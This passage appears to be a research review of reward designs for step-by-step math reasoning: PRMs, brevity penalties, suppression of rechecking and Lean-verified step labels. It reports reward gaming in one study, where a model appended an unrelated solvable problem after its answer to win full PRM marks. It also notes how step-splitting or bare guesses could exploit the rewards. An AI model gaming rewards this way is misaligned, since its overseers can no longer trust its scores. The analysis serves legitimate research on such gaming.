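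$$r_k = \Delta_k - P\,w_k, \qquad w_k \propto e^{-(\ell_k-\ell_{k-1})/\tau}.$$

The weights *w* add up to 1, and the steps with the smallest gains get the largest weights. The constant τ controls how uneven the weights are.

Suppose the target is 500 tokens and a two-step response has 750. With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.5. The first step raises ℓ by 1, and the second rechecks the result without changing ℓ. With τ = 0.5, the recheck receives 88% of the penalty. The reward is about 0.94 for the first step and −0.44 for the recheck.

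These step rewards affect training only when the final answer is right. The results below are averages over six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Tokens | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 42.3% | 9,988 | 26.7% |
| None | 45.7% | 6,613 | 32.5% |
| Static: a fixed penalty on each step | 42.7% | 2,930 | 25.2% |
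| Uniform: *P* spread evenly over the steps | 46.3% | 5,499 | 32.9% |
| Adaptive: more of *P* on low-gain steps | 46.5% | 4,367 | 34.0% |

The static penalty cuts the most text but loses nearly all the accuracy gain from training. The adaptive penalty's accuracy lead over the uniform one is too small to mean much, and on AIME 2025 the uniform penalty did better, 25.4% to 23.3%. The adaptive penalty's main advantage is that it uses 21% fewer tokens for about the same accuracy.

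Responses became a third shorter even without a length penalty. One likely reason is that training subtracts the average step reward from each step's reward. Progress rewards are never negative, so the average is positive, and a step that makes no progress ends up with a negative reward. The 12,000-token limit on responses during training may also have contributed.

Li and colleagues tested whether their measure identifies important steps by deleting late steps from correct solutions and letting the model continue. Deleting high-gain steps lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, compared with 5.5 points for random steps and 1.3 points for low-gain steps. The measure therefore finds steps that help the model reach the answer.

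This method doesn't identify the steps that make the argument valid. In the earlier quadratic problem, "The two roots add up to 1, so one of them is 3" is unjustified, but it would probably raise the probability of the answer 3 and earn a reward. A remark that *x* isn't zero, which justifies dividing by *x*, might not change that probability, in which case it would receive a large share of the penalty.

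### Do PRMs prefer longer steps?

Some PRMs may have the opposite bias within a single step. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened steps by repeating text or having a language model reword them, without changing their meaning. The PRM they tested gave the longer versions higher scores.

Their correction starts from the PRM's score *r* for a step of length ℓ and computes

$$r^* = r\,\sigma(b) - c\,\sigma(b) - \alpha\,\ell.$$

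The number *b* comes from a second network that learns to estimate how much of the score is due to length and wordy style, and σ maps *b* to the range from 0 to 1. The constants *c* and α set the strength of the two corrections.

They tested this with best-of-16 selection on MATH-500, using solutions by Llama 3 70B. The corrected PRM picked a correct answer for 49.2% of problems, compared with 44.8% for the original, and its picks were 44% shorter. The simple length penalty αℓ alone shortened the picks by 11% and left accuracy unchanged, so the accuracy gain came from the rest of the method.

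This conflicts with the tests by Tiwari and colleagues, in which adding words to solutions lowered the average score by 0.01 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and 0.03 for Skywork's PRM. The two groups used different edits, and Zheng and colleagues measured the bias on single steps, while Tiwari and colleagues scored whole solutions. Under the minimum rule, lengthening a step doesn't affect the solution's score unless it changes the lowest step score.

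Zheng and colleagues also raised selection accuracy with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM from 45.0% to 49.0%, but that doesn't prove this PRM was biased towards longer solutions. A length penalty will make almost any PRM pick shorter solutions, and accuracy can rise simply because right solutions tend to be shorter than wrong ones.

If a PRM overrates wordy steps, combining it with the minimum rule would favour solutions made of a few long steps. The correction could reverse this incentive. Its penalty, αℓ, applies to each step separately, so a model in training could raise its minimum score by cutting a long step in two.

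### Which rewards push which way, and what they check

| Reward | Favours | What judges validity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product or minimum of step scores | fewer steps | the PRM |
| Sum of positive step scores | more steps of the kinds that score well | the PRM |
| Average step reward subtracted from each step (Cheng and colleagues) | one long step | the PRM, with one score for everything |
| Step rewards divided by the step count (*ScalePRM*) | one long step | the PRM's labels and verdict |
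| Share of correct steps (*ScalePRM*) | many small steps | the PRM's labels and verdict |
| Conciseness score (Wang and colleagues) | less text and less repetition | nothing beyond the final answer |
| Paragraph penalty (Wu and colleagues) | fewer paragraphs, later longer ones | nothing beyond the final answer |
| Stepwise penalty (Li and colleagues) | less text that doesn't make the answer more probable | nothing beyond the final answer |
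| Length correction (*CoLD*) | shorter steps | the PRM |

None of these rewards uses a proof assistant. When a PRM judges the steps, its mistakes affect the reward, and merging steps gives the PRM fewer chances to detect an error. *ScalePRM*'s judgement of the whole solution was also easy to exploit. When the rules allowed text after the final answer, the model appended an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the PRM gave full marks.

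The three rewards that check only the final answer can't distinguish a short proof from a short guess. Under Step Pruner's formula, a bare "*x* = 3" earns the maximum reward for the quadratic problem, and so does a one-paragraph solution that relies on the unjustified step about the sum of the roots.

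## Do brevity rewards suppress verification steps?

Models trained to write less seem to recheck their work less. This lowers accuracy only slightly on average, but may lower it more on hard problems. The evidence comes from counting words and behaviours and from checking final answers. None of the studies below tests whether shorter solutions also leave out steps that the argument needs, a loss that a proof assistant could detect.

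### Deleting a recheck and deleting a justification

Here is a short solution to the earlier problem, in which *x* is a positive number and *x*² = *x* + 6.

1. (*x* − 3)(*x* + 2) = 0.
2. *x* is positive, so *x* + 2 is not zero.
3. So *x* − 3 = 0, and *x* = 3.
4. Check: 3² = 9, and 3 + 6 = 9.

Step 2 is a justification step, because step 3 depends on it. Step 4 is a recheck step. In Lean the solution could look like this:

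```lean
example (x : ℝ) (hpos : 0 < x) (h : x ^ 2 = x + 6) : x = 3 := by
  have h1 : (x - 3) * (x + 2) = 0 := by linear_combination h
  have h2 : x + 2 ≠ 0 := by positivity
  have h3 : x - 3 = 0 := (mul_eq_zero.mp h1).resolve_right h2
  have h4 : (3 : ℝ) ^ 2 = 3 + 6 := by norm_num
  linarith
```

If someone deletes the line `h4`, Lean still accepts the proof, because no other line uses it. If they delete `h2`, Lean reports an error at `h3`, which depends on the second factor being nonzero. A stronger tactic, such as `nlinarith`, might prove `h3` without `h2`, and Lean would then accept the solution without step 2.

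Lean's labels also don't credit a successful recheck. Suppose a model makes the sign error, concludes that *x* = 2, finds that 2 doesn't fit the equation, and factors again to get 3. In a second solution, it makes the same error and stops at 2. Lean rejects the faulty factoring in both solutions, and under the first-error convention every later step is labeled incorrect. An auditor could see the value of the recheck only by comparing the final answers.

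The same sentence can be a recheck in one problem and a justification in another. If the problem were to solve √(*x* + 6) = *x*, squaring both sides would give the same quadratic, but −2 would satisfy only the quadratic. Many solutions rule out −2 by substituting both candidates into the original equation. A program that searches for the word "check" would count this substitution as a recheck, although the argument needs it.

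### How much less models recheck

*ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a correct answer full reward if it is at most 10% longer than the shortest correct answer the model has found so far for that problem, and half the reward if it is longer. After this training, a set of nine words and phrases associated with hesitation and backtracking appeared 78.8% less often, and "wait" alone appeared 86% less often. The average number of steps fell from 218.3 to 80.6, while accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%.

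Shorter solutions contain fewer of almost any word, so the rate per step is more informative than the raw count. If the 78.8% refers to raw counts, the rate fell by about 43%, so training cut hesitation more than it cut other text.

These words are only a rough measure of rechecking. The list includes "but", "however" and "another", and leaves out "check" and "verify". It would count "But *x* is positive, so *x* + 2 is not zero", which is a justification, and miss "Substituting 3 gives 9 on both sides", which is a recheck. Some of the drop could therefore come from fewer justifications.

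*DeepCompress* (Liang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to look for behaviours instead of words. It tested four 7-billion-parameter models on problems that the original Qwen2.5 model had failed to solve. One had no length reward, one had a fixed penalty on length, one had a fixed bonus for length, and one had an adaptive reward, which favours short answers on problems the model solves more often than average and long answers on the rest. The rates per 1,000 tokens below are calculated from the paper's averages.

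| Length reward | Reflections per answer | Tokens | Reflections per 1,000 tokens | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.59 | 7,180 | 0.36 | 11.4% |
| Fixed penalty | 2.20 | 2,520 | 0.87 | 9.9% |
| Adaptive | 2.64 | 5,942 | 0.44 | 13.8% |
| Fixed bonus | 2.87 | 13,575 | 0.21 | 11.9% |

The fixed penalty removed 65% of the text but only 15% of the reflections, so the number of reflections per 1,000 tokens more than doubled. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the penalty mostly removed text other than reflections, which is the opposite of the result in *ExpThink*.

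The count may be misleading, though. GPT-4o is instructed to list behaviours with examples, so it may list "verification" once for a solution that contains thirty rechecks. That would explain why the longest answers have over five times as many tokens as the shortest but only 30% more reflections. The list also covers backtracking, setting subgoals and working through cases, so a solution can lose all its rechecks and still score well.

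The adaptive reward produced slightly more reflections in 17% less text, and it led to more success than any other reward. A reward can evidently shorten answers on average without reducing this measure of reflection, at least if it stops favouring short answers when the model performs poorly.

In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that a compressed model sometimes reflected more than the original. They examined a 1.5-billion-parameter model that another group had trained with a mild length penalty. The penalty had roughly halved the average response length on MATH-500, but responses got longer on 6% of the questions. Liu and colleagues read the longer responses and traced some of the extra length to "self-affirmation reflections", which restate or confirm something that is already right.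 In their example, the compressed model reaches the answer sooner than the original but then writes more to confirm it.

They sampled only three responses per question from each model, and length varies a lot between samples, so some questions would get longer responses by chance. The 6% is therefore weak evidence that the penalty made the model recheck more on particular problems, but better evidence that it left many useless rechecks in place, because it applies to the whole response and doesn't target unnecessary sentences.

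### The case that most rechecks are waste

*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to classify the steps of four reasoning models. Reflective steps often made up a third or more of a solution. For Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of the reflective steps were rechecks, and most of the rest changed the strategy. Between 85% and 95% of the rechecks confirmed the earlier result. The models also reflected more on MATH-500 than on the harder AIME problems, which is hard to explain if they recheck where errors are likely.

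A human expert labelled 1,000 reflective steps and got similar results. Of the 482 rechecks, 54 corrected an error, or about one in nine.

At a rate of one in nine, most rechecks are useless, but many solutions could still contain a useful one. If a solution has ten rechecks, and each has an independent one-in-nine chance of correcting an error, the chance that at least one does is about 70%. The true chance is probably lower, because errors cluster in hard problems.

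Long and colleagues also collected about 10,000 rechecks with the surrounding text, and GPT-5 classified about 30% of them as necessary, which makes rechecks look more useful than the paper's other figure does. The two figures may differ because they count different units. A single recheck can contain several confirming steps before the one that exposes the mistake.

They then tested what happens without rechecks. Whenever a model began one, they inserted a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking. In a second version, they did this only if more than 80% of the 30 most similar past rechecks had been unnecessary. The changes below are averages over five benchmarks, with accuracy changes in percentage points.

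| Model | Accuracy, all suppressed | Length, all suppressed | Accuracy, some suppressed | Length, some suppressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.4 | −11.4% | +0.5 | −8.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | −2.5 | −11.0% | −0.9 | −7.8% |
| QwQ-32B | −1.7 | −12.7% | +0.6 | −8.9% |

This is good evidence that models can skip many of their rechecks, but it also suggests that the remaining ones matter. For each model, the selective version kept an extra 3% or 4% of the original text and was about two points more accurate. A brevity reward that treats all tokens alike can protect that extra text only through the text's effect on the final answer.

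Rechecking can also do harm. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai et al., 2026) describes "answer drift", in which a model reaches the right answer, keeps going and ends with a wrong one. It also includes cases in which the model never stops. On one AIME problem, a 4-billion-parameter model correctly computed 2304 − 2025 = 279, then verified it in one way after another until it ran out of tokens. It got no credit because it never gave a final answer.

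Lee and colleagues also sorted solutions to AIME 2024 problems into five groups by length and compared the right and wrong solutions in each group. In every group except the longest, the wrong solutions recomputed numbers 1.5 to 3 times as often as the right ones. They conclude that recomputation is part of how solutions fail. But they didn't compare solutions to the same problem, and a hard problem can cause both wrong answers and extra recomputation. Their program also counts a number as recomputed if it appears three times in calculations, even if the solution is only using it again.

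Their remedy scores each stretch of reasoning by the intermediate answer it leads to, rather than rewarding brevity directly. During training, a stretch gets credit if that answer is right, less credit if it only confirms a right answer again, and a penalty if the answer is wrong. Compared with the same training method without these rewards, average accuracy rose from 58.1% to 59.5% and length stayed almost the same. The model gave up on approaches 41% less often, but wrote phrases such as "that can't be right" 13% more often.

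One of their examples shows why such phrases can be worth keeping. In a problem about two touching circles, the trained model got 24 for a distance that had to be 6. It went back, found that it had misunderstood how the circles touch, and solved the problem. A model with ordinary training never found the misunderstanding and tried eight sets of numbers before it reached its length limit.

### What average accuracy can hide

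A model can stop doing rechecks it sometimes needs without a noticeable drop in its benchmark average. Suppose 2% of a model's solutions contain an error that only a recheck would catch, and the model catches half of them. If it stops rechecking, its accuracy falls by one point. On a 500-problem test with accuracy around 82%, sampling error has a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so a one-point drop would be hard to detect.

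Lee and colleagues also tested a plain brevity bonus, which gives the shortest right answer to each problem the largest reward.

| Benchmark | No bonus | Brevity bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OlympiadBench | 67.3% | 66.5% |
| Minerva Math | 53.3% | 56.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 61.8% | 58.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 45.4% | 45.9% |
| Average | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The averages are almost identical because a gain on Minerva Math, a set of university science problems, offsets a loss on AIME 2024. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to weaker self-correction. They may be right, but there was no such loss on AIME 2025, and each AIME set has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

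Liu and colleagues ran suppression experiments on more models. They blocked a model from writing "wait" unless it gave the word a probability above some threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, only the highest-probability uses remain.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 31.7% → 28.3% | 82.7% → 81.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 50.8% → 47.1% | 92.6% → 93.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 70.4% → 66.3% | 93.8% → 93.8% |
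| QwQ-32B | 78.3% → 76.7% | 95.4% → 94.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.4% → 78.8% | 96.4% → 95.6% |

All five models got worse on AIME 2024, by 2.9 points on average, compared with 0.4 points on MATH-500. If the suppression had no effect, the chance of all five getting worse would be about 1 in 32. I would not rely on this too heavily, because these results use the most extreme of five thresholds, 0.9, and the results at 0.7 are mixed. But I would expect a larger drop on AIME if rechecks matter more on hard problems.

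Liu and colleagues also removed unconfident uses of "wait" during training, on top of the mild length penalty. When they filtered a quarter of the training responses this way, average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 66.6% to 65.7%. When they filtered all the responses, it fell to 62.3%, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 30.3% to 24.0%. They suggest that accuracy fell because the filter also shortened wrong responses, which made them less useful as negative examples. This is a different cause from lost rechecks.

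The strength of the length penalty matters at least as much as its design. Bian and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with four different rewards for correct answers that are too long.

| Reward for a long right answer | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Tokens on MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 27.9% | 81.0% | 4,636 |
| 0.7 | 35.8% | 84.8% | 2,343 |
| 0.5 (default) | 28.8% | 82.2% | 1,417 |
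| 0.3 | 16.9% | 70.4% | 651 |
| 0 | 7.9% | 43.6% | 314 |

The default setting raised accuracy on both tests relative to the untrained model, but it scored 7 points lower than the milder setting on AIME 2024 and 2.6 points lower on MATH-500. Reinforcement learning usually raises accuracy by itself, so a comparison with the untrained model can hide accuracy lost to the brevity pressure. The table doesn't show how much of the loss comes from missing rechecks, because a 314-token response has little room for other reasoning either.

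Bian and colleagues also split MATH-500 into five groups of 100 problems by the length of the original model's responses. Overall accuracy rose from 82.2% to 83.0%, but it fell from 87% to 80% in the group with the second-longest responses. It rose from 41% to 52% in the group with the longest, partly because many of the original responses had hit the token limit. The seven-problem drop could be chance, and when they grouped problems by official difficulty instead, accuracy at the second-hardest level rose by 6.3 points.

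Liang and colleagues give a more general reason to distrust single-attempt accuracy. They sampled 8,192 responses to each problem from models without a length reward and sorted the responses by length. Shorter responses were more often right on a single attempt, but with 32 attempts the longer ones usually did as well or better, which means they solved some problems that the shorter ones rarely solved.

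#### Planting an error

None of these studies planted errors to see whether a model would catch them, a much more sensitive test than benchmark accuracy. A researcher could give two models, one trained with a brevity reward and one without, the same partial solutions to continue, each containing a step that Lean has refuted, such as the sign error. If the model trained for brevity corrects 20% of these errors and the other corrects 50%, a few hundred partial solutions would show the difference clearly. The test should also include an equal number of sound partial solutions, to show how often each model abandons correct work.

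A strong model may check its work without writing the check down. For example, it may not need to write "3² = 9" to confirm that 3 works. Counting "wait" would understate how much such a model checks, but planted errors would still show whether it catches them. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models get better at reasoning without written steps as their base models get better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. It lists pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data as influences, but does not list length penalties separately.

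### Do shorter solutions omit justifications?

None of these studies translated solutions into a formal language, so they can't show whether brevity rewards remove justification steps. They might, because most of the rewards check only the final answer, which a model can often reach without stating why a step is allowed. But a shorter solution also makes fewer claims that need justification.

The problem is easier when the solution is already a Lean proof. Lean can check each shortened version, and training can give the brevity reward only to versions that pass. In the proof above, the model can delete `h4` and collect the reward, but it can't delete `h2` unless it finds another way to prove `h3`. Every rewarded proof is then valid, as long as the theorem stays fixed and the checker rejects placeholders such as `sorry`.

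Even so, shortening a proof may remove explanation that helps a reader. Lean accepts both the four-sentence proof that 2*t* ≤ 1 + *t*² and the one-line version, but only the longer one explains the argument.

A brevity reward on prose solutions has no such safeguard. Someone could formalize every shortened solution during training, but that would take a lot of work, and the translator might silently fill in whatever the model left out.

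#### A paired experiment

A researcher could use existing tools to measure the effect on justifications. They would train two copies of one model on the same problems for the same number of updates. One copy would get a reward for right answers, and the other would get the same reward plus a brevity term. Both would then solve new problems, and the main comparison would use only the problems that both got right, so that a difference in accuracy isn't mistaken for a difference in rigour. This leaves out the problems on which brevity did the most damage, so the researcher should report those separately.

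The same translator would formalize all the solutions without knowing which model wrote them. It would record the reasons given for each step and list any premise it had to add. The list matters because a translator may add more premises to a terse solution, which would hide the gaps the experiment is meant to detect.

Lean would then run the same two checks as in the proposed audit of early flags, first with only the step's stated reasons and then with all the problem's assumptions. Each check would end in "accepted", "refuted" or "undecided". A step has a proven gap if Lean refutes it in the first check and accepts it in the second. For example, a solution might say, "(*x* − 3)(*x* + 2) = 0, so *x* = 3." Lean would refute this step in the first check because *x* could be −2, then accept it in the second if the problem's assumptions include that *x* is positive. If the first check is undecided,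 the step shouldn't count as a gap.

The main result should be the number of gaps per solution. The number per step can rise for an uninteresting reason, as in this made-up case:

| Solution | Steps | Rechecks among them | Gaps | Gaps per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without brevity reward | 20 | 12 | 1 | 5% |
| With brevity reward | 8 | 0 | 1 | 12.5% |

The brevity reward removed twelve rechecks and no justifications, yet the rate per step more than doubled.

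The experiment wouldn't need many problems. If the difference in gaps between paired solutions has a standard deviation σ of 1, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting an average difference δ of 0.2 at the usual 5% significance level, the number of pairs is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{2.8}{0.2}\right)^2 = 196.$$

More would be needed if many steps remain undecided. Mathematicians should also read a sample of the gaps, because Lean often rejects steps for unjustified assumptions, many of which a teacher would forgive.

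To help explain the result, the researcher could collect a third set of solutions by asking the model trained without the brevity term to write concisely, adjusting the request until its solutions are about as long as the other model's. If both sets of short solutions have the same number of gaps, the cause is terse writing in general. If the model trained for brevity leaves more gaps at the same length, its training has made it worse at choosing what to keep.

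## Does training on machine-checked labels bring step scores closer to validity?

Training on machine-checked labels probably brings step scores closer to validity, though the evidence comes from two experiments. PRMs trained on formal steps with FoVer, the method from Kamoi and colleagues, got clearly better at telling valid prose steps from invalid ones. The gains from LeanPRM's labels are larger on some tests, but part of them comes from learning LeanPRM's labelling rules. Neither group trained the same model on the same steps with labels from another source, so nobody knows how much the machine-checked labels themselves contributed.

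### LeanPRM's labels against human labels

This comparison uses the two copies of Qwen3-4B that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained with the same recipe, one on Lean-derived labels and one on PRM800K's human labels. The 500 updates covered 32,000 solutions, about three passes through LeanPRM but less than half of PRM800K. More human-labelled data probably wouldn't have helped much, because the PRM800K copy's results on its own validation data changed little in the second half of training.

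The reward for an answer, which labels every step and gives an overall verdict, is

$$r = 0.7\,R_{\text{step}} + 0.3\,V,$$

where *V* is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. If the proof contains an error, *R*_step = *R*_c × *R*_i. Here *R*_c is the share of correct steps that the model labels correct, and *R*_i is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. If the proof has no error, *R*_step is 1 when the model accepts every step and 0 otherwise.

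In the six-step proof from an earlier section, the first error is in step 5, so steps 5 and 6 count as incorrect.

| The model … | *R*_c | *R*_i | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| flags steps 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| flags only step 5 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.65 |
| flags only step 6 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.65 |
| flags every step | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| accepts every step | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |

The last two rows show why the formula multiplies *R*_c and *R*_i. An average would give both constant answers half of the step reward, whereas the product gives them none. This holds only for proofs that contain both correct and incorrect steps. If step 1 is wrong, every step counts as incorrect, and a model that flags every step gets the full reward. A model that accepts every step also gets the full reward on every correct proof.

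The formula also rewards following the first-error convention, since a model that flags only step 5 loses about a third of the reward. Both copies were trained under this rule, so it can't explain the differences between them.

#### Results on four outside benchmarks

Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench test verdicts on long proofs. Their scores average accuracy on correct proofs and accuracy on flawed ones, so guessing gives about 50. PRMBench measures how often a model finds the first wrong step. ProcessBench, which uses shorter solutions, reports F1.

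| Benchmark | Untrained | PRM800K labels | LeanPRM labels | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 83.1 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 48.6 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 80.7 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 84.9 |

The LeanPRM copy beats the PRM800K copy on three of the four outside benchmarks and loses by 8.1 points on ProcessBench. It scores three points higher than Claude Sonnet 5 on LeanPRM's own benchmark, but Sonnet is ahead on all four outside benchmarks, by ten points or more on three of them. The LeanPRM copy's lead over Sonnet must therefore come largely from having been trained on LeanPRM's way of labelling proofs. That training must also have had some broader benefit, because the LeanPRM copy beats the PRM800K copy on tests that other people built and labelled.

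The comparison with the untrained model exaggerates the gains from training. The untrained model scores 37.1 on Hard2Verify, which is worse than guessing, probably because an answer in the wrong format counts as a mistake, and either kind of training teaches the format.

Some of the improvement on IMO-GradingBench may only be greater strictness. About 30% of its proofs are fully correct, but the PRM800K copy accepts about 79% of them all. Combined with the copy's score of 57.0, that rate implies that it accepts roughly 89% of the correct proofs and 75% of the flawed ones. A model that rejected more proofs could score higher without locating errors any better, since this benchmark only checks the overall verdict.

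Best-of-16 selection is a harder test because the model has to choose among proofs of the same problem. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had each copy pick at random from the proofs it accepted. The LeanPRM copy picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the PRM800K copy and 32.4% for random selection. There are only 30 problems, so the gap between the two copies is less than one problem. A model can get many verdicts right by giving low scores to all proofs of hard problems, but that doesn't help it choose between two proofs of the same problem. This may be why the LeanPRM copy does so much better on verdicts than on selection.

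On ProcessBench, Lean-derived labels made almost no difference. The 4-billion-parameter model's score went from 74.3 to 74.9, and the 8-billion-parameter model's went from 79.5 to 79.3. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect that LeanPRM's stricter standard of justification may have hidden a real improvement. ProcessBench's short solutions also resemble those in PRM800K, which gives the copy trained on PRM800K an advantage.

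The main problem with the comparison is that the labels and the kind of text changed together. PRM800K contains short solutions with final answers, while LeanPRM contains proofs. On three of the four benchmarks, the model that scores better is the one whose training text looks more like the test. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't train a model on the same proofs with labels from a language-model judge. If that model also scored about 72 on Hard2Verify, checking the labels with Lean would have added almost nothing.

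The results rule out the alternative explanation that practice at mathematics alone produces a better verifier. The copy trained to solve problems raised its accuracy on its own validation problems from 30.0% to 47.5%, but it got worse at judging solutions on all four outside benchmarks.

### FoVer's transfer from formulas to prose

FoVer's results are easier to interpret because its training steps look very different from its test steps. Kamoi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 40,000 steps of logic and Isabelle code, half of them wrong, then had them score the prose steps in ProcessBench. AUROC, the chance that a valid step scores higher than an invalid one, rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

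A better fit to a labelling convention explains little of this result. The test uses only the steps up to the first error, so the rule for labelling later steps doesn't matter. AUROC also stays the same if a PRM lowers all its scores without changing their order. Similarity between the two sets of text can't be the reason either, since one is formulas and code and the other is prose.

However, the baseline is the same language model with no training in judging steps, so any sensible labels might have helped. Training on 10,000 steps worked about as well in best-of-7 selection as training on all 40,000. It looks to me as if the model learned a general habit of checking more than new mathematics, but we would need a control trained on labels from a language model to tell.

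The gains in best-of-7 selection were smaller. Average accuracy on four maths benchmarks rose from 53.0% to 54.7% with the Llama PRM and from 64.8% to 66.2% with the Qwen PRM. On MATH, accuracy with the Llama PRM fell from 54.4% to 53.6%, a difference of two problems out of 250. Some of the larger gains were outside mathematics. On three sets of reasoning puzzles, average accuracy rose from 74.0% to 80.0% with the Llama PRM, but by only one percentage point with the Qwen PRM.

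Training can bring scores closer to one standard of validity and further from another, as one of FoVer's mistakes shows. A problem asks which integer *x* satisfies 3/5 < *x*/7 < 7/9. The solution correctly reaches 189 < 45*x* < 245, then divides by 45 and writes 4.2 < *x* < 5.44. The untrained Llama model scored this step 1.00, and the trained one scored it 0.68. Kamoi and colleagues consider the lower score too strict, because 245/45 is 5.444… and the rounding doesn't change the answer.

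The lower score is defensible if *x* can be any real number, since 5.442 satisfies the first inequality but not the rounded one. If the formal version assumes that *x* is an integer, the rounded inequality follows and Lean could prove it, though a teacher would accept the step with or without that assumption.

### Using Lean's verdicts as the step rewards

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses no PRM. Its models write only Lean code, and the result of Lean's check on each tactic replaces a learned step score.

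An attempted proof gets an outcome reward of 1 if Lean accepts all of it and 0 otherwise. Each tactic *T* also gets a score:

$$\varphi(T) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if Lean accepts the whole proof}\\ -0.05 & \text{if the proof fails and } T \text{ comes before the first error}\\ -0.1 & \text{if the proof fails and } T \text{ is at or after the first error.}\end{cases}$$

Kim and Yun call this *first-error propagation*. It is LeanPRM's first-error convention, with much the same justification.

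Training then subtracts the share of attempts at the theorem that succeeded. If one attempt in four succeeds, each tactic in the successful attempt gets +0.75. In a failed attempt with five tactics, where the third is the first to fail, the first two get −0.05 − 0.25 = −0.30 and the last three get −0.35. Training therefore discourages valid tactics in failed proofs almost as much as invalid ones.

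With *first-token credit*, this number applies only to the first token of each tactic, while the outcome reward affects every token. The first token usually belongs to the tactic's name, such as `apply` or `have`, and the choice of tactic largely determines what the proof does next.

The table gives the share of theorems that STP-Lean, a 7-billion-parameter prover, proved in 64 attempts.

| Training reward | miniF2F | ProofNet |
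| --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Whole proof only | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Tactics only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Whole proof and tactics | 59.2% | 19.0% |

Adding tactic scores to the whole-proof reward gained 1.3 points on miniF2F, which is about three theorems, and nothing on ProofNet. With a second prover, the gains were 0.4 points on miniF2F and 0.9 on ProofNet. Tactic scores did not help without the whole-proof reward. Two details of the method mattered about as much as the tactic scores. On miniF2F, the combined reward's result fell from 59.2% to 58.2% without first-error propagation, and to 57.8% when every token of a tactic got the credit.

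These are modest gains for fairly weak provers, and they don't show that Lean's verdicts are better than a learned PRM's scores. Kim and Yun write that they didn't test a PRM because no suitable step-labelled data exists for Lean. That claim seems too strong, since FormL4 already labels lines of Lean proofs by the first compiler error.

Lean's verdicts also don't measure whether a step is useful. In one failed proof about an unknown function, the trained model plugs nine pairs of numbers into the given equation, simplifies the results and calls `omega`, a tactic for integer arithmetic that can't handle the problem. Lean rejects only the `omega` line. The earlier lines are valid but don't advance the proof, and they get the smaller penalty. A PRM that predicts success might have scored them lower.

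The method also unintentionally rewards brevity, because an attempt that Lean can't check within 15 seconds counts as a failure. Limits of 10 or 15 seconds sometimes worked better than 30, and Kim and Yun think the shorter limits teach the model to write more concise proofs.

### VeriBound's theoretical guarantee

Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, try to prove that a PRM trained on formal steps will also work on other kinds of reasoning. In simplified notation, their bound is

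$$E_{\text{test}} \le E_{\text{train}} + \Delta + D + 2D\Lambda + C.$$

*E*_train is the PRM's error on its training labels, and *E*_test is its expected error on the new steps. Δ is the share of machine-checked labels that are wrong. *D* measures how much the training steps differ from the new steps. Λ is a limit on how sharply the PRM's score can change between similar steps, and *C* accounts for the model's complexity and the limited amount of data.

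The bound is useless for FoVer because *D* is close to 1. *D* is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same set of steps. Every FoVer training step is in the set of steps written as logical formulas or Isabelle code, and practically no ordinary prose step is. With *D* this large, the theorem only limits the PRM's error to at most about 100%. Rahman and Alsharari report results for values of *D* between 0.05 and 0.30, but they don't explain how they measured *D*.

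*D* also compares only the steps, not the standards for labelling them. If the training labels reject the rounding step above and the test labels accept it, the PRM can learn its training labels perfectly and still be wrong on the test, even when *D* is 0. The bound leaves out this difference in labelling standards, which is what makes the LeanPRM results hard to interpret.

The paper reports that the bound is 1.5 to 2.3 times the measured error, but its numbers conflict. One table gives an error of 7.8% and a bound of 15.2%. Another gives an accuracy of 78.6% for what seems to be the same PRM, which means an error of 21.4%, well above the bound. I wouldn't use VeriBound to decide whether a PRM is good enough.

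### Replacing, retraining or spot-checking a PRM

Someone who finds that a PRM disagrees with Lean can use Lean to score steps instead, retrain the PRM on machine-checked labels, or keep the PRM and regularly check a sample of its scores.

| Option | Cost | Coverage | Exposure to reward gaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the PRM with Lean | low for Lean code, high for prose | whatever people or models can formalize | low for the proof, higher for the translation |
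| Retrain the PRM | labelling and training once | any prose, with uneven accuracy | untested |
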